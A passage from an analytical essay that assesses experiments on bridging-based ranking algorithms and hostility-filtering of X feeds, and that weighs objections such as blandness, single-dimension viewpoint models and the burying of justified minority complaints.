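The paper's subtitle describes reducing polarisation "without Sacrificing Engagement". In its headline figures, time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. These figures probably contain a mistake, because the paper presents them as results for all five rankings, but they are practically identical to its separate results for the two Uprank Bridging rankings combined. The same is true of the figures for engagement actions. Averaging the five rankings in the table gives a gain on X of only about 0.13 minutes a day.

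The results for single rankings are a better test of the claim. Both rankings that significantly reduced polarisation left total engagement actions about the same, at roughly six a day. For Add News, the uncertainty runs from a loss of about 6% to a gain of about 4%. The claim is therefore reasonable for these two rankings across the three platforms combined. But participants spent about 7% less time on Facebook under both rankings, and the extra time they spent on X doesn't make up for Facebook's loss.

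The claim doesn't hold for Diverse Approval, which reduced time on X by about a sixth and engagement actions by 9% without clearly reducing polarisation. The subtitle also doesn't mention that Add News, which had the largest effect on polarisation, had the largest negative effect on people's experiences.

Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone. The ranking would then cover phones, users who became less polarised would share less polarising material, and politicians and journalists might write differently to reach more people. These reasons are plausible, but the experiment couldn't test them.

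### Hiding hostile posts on X

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) describes a shorter experiment that changed the X feeds of 1,256 Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024 by removing hostility. A language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, including partisan animosity, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship. The researchers counted a post as polarising if it expressed at least four. Such posts made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

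After three days with unchanged feeds, the researchers altered the feeds for a week. In one experiment, with 727 people, they moved hostile posts far down the treatment group's feeds, and that group saw 91% fewer of them than the control group. The treatment group ended the week feeling 2.1 points warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). In the other experiment, with 529 people, the treatment group saw more hostile posts and ended 2.5 points colder. People also reported less anger and sadness in surveys inside the feed when hostile posts were rarer, but this effect had disappeared by the survey after the experiment. The researchers found no significant change in time spent on X, likes or reposts.

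Stray and colleagues call their 1.5-point change similar to this result, but the two figures measure different things. Piccardi and colleagues measured only feelings about the other party, while Stray and colleagues' figure is a change in the gap between feelings about the two parties. The longer experiment found no significant change in feelings about the other party alone. Piccardi and colleagues also accepted only people whose feeds contained a fair amount of politics, so their ranking had more to change.

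Neither study shows that approval from both sides is what reduces hostility. Piccardi and colleagues removed hostile posts without considering who approved of them, and one of the two successful rankings in the longer experiment also moved hostile posts down. A community that wants its members to dislike each other less might do better to start by removing hostile posts or ranking them lower.

### Objections to bridging, and some replies

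Bridging may favour bland posts, since a post can win on its lowest approval rate without anyone being enthusiastic about it. If a guide to sprint training on the cycling forum gets approval from 95% of racers and 20% of commuters, and a pun gets 80% from each group, the pun ranks first. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue similarly complained to the Oversight Board that notes tend to appear on low-stakes posts while the most polarising misinformation goes unanswered. People spent less time on X under Diverse Approval, which might be further evidence of blandness, although that ranking also replaced posts from accounts they had chosen to follow.

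Ovadya and Thorburn's broader definition partly addresses this problem. A platform could rank posts by how sharply reactions split instead of by the lowest approval rate. The sprint guide would then be penalized only for commuters who hated it, not for those who merely skipped it.

Bridging also needs a divide that stays the same across topics. X's model gives each rater a single number for viewpoint. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X does this to avoid overfitting, or learning chance patterns in the data, and expects to add more dimensions as the data grows. Until then, the model can miss disagreements that don't follow the main divide. Suppose the main divide on the cycling forum is between racers and commuters, but experienced cyclists on both sides look down on beginners' questions. The model would treat their shared contempt as agreement across the divide. The Oversight Board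 fears the same problem on a larger scale in countries where politics, religion, language and caste divide people in different ways, because majority groups could agree on a note that harms a minority.

A platform can learn the groups from votes and update them rather than fix them in advance, and the lowest-approval rule works with any number of groups. But each extra group can block a post, so a forum with ten groups might pass hardly any posts.

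The most serious objection is that bridging may bury a justified complaint from a minority. Suppose the 40 B members of the forum complain that A members keep insulting them. All 40 approve of the complaint, but only six of the 60 A members do. Its lowest approval rate in either group is 10%, so it ranks above the insults, which no B member likes, but below any harmless post that a fifth of each group enjoys. A members can therefore keep a complaint about their own behavior ranked low by not approving of it. Community Notes may also discourage dissent directly. According to *Auditing the Auditors* (2026), people who rate a note as helpful may receive negative feedback if the system later classifies it as unhelpful.

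Proponents reply that they don't want to suppress conflict. Ovadya and Thorburn's definition of bridging leaves room for "productive conflict", and Stray and colleagues, who include Thorburn, write that their goal is "not to eliminate conflict or enforce consensus" but to make conflict constructive. Even with that aim, the lowest-approval rule ranks a fair complaint no higher than an insult if both divide people equally. Ranking by how a post is written, as the Uprank Bridging rankings do, could give a calm and well-reasoned complaint a better chance. But the version that significantly reduced polarisation also moved down posts expressing "moral outrage", and people who have been insulted for months may reasonably express it. A jury that includes the people affected, or reserved slots for minorities, would protect such complaints better.

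Finally, bridging rewards agreement across groups, which the community may not value. Members of r/AskHistorians want answers with evidence, but a vivid story without sources might please both casual readers and enthusiasts, and bridging would then promote it. A forum for one side of a political dispute has even less reason to care what its opponents approve of.

Ovadya and Thorburn are open about this, since they define bridging by its aim of increasing understanding and trust across divides. A community could reasonably adopt that aim, especially if its members have nowhere else to go and must put up with one another. But it would be choosing a value rather than discovering one in its votes. It would also need a fair way to choose, because in a simple majority vote the 60 A members could keep the ranking that already favours them.
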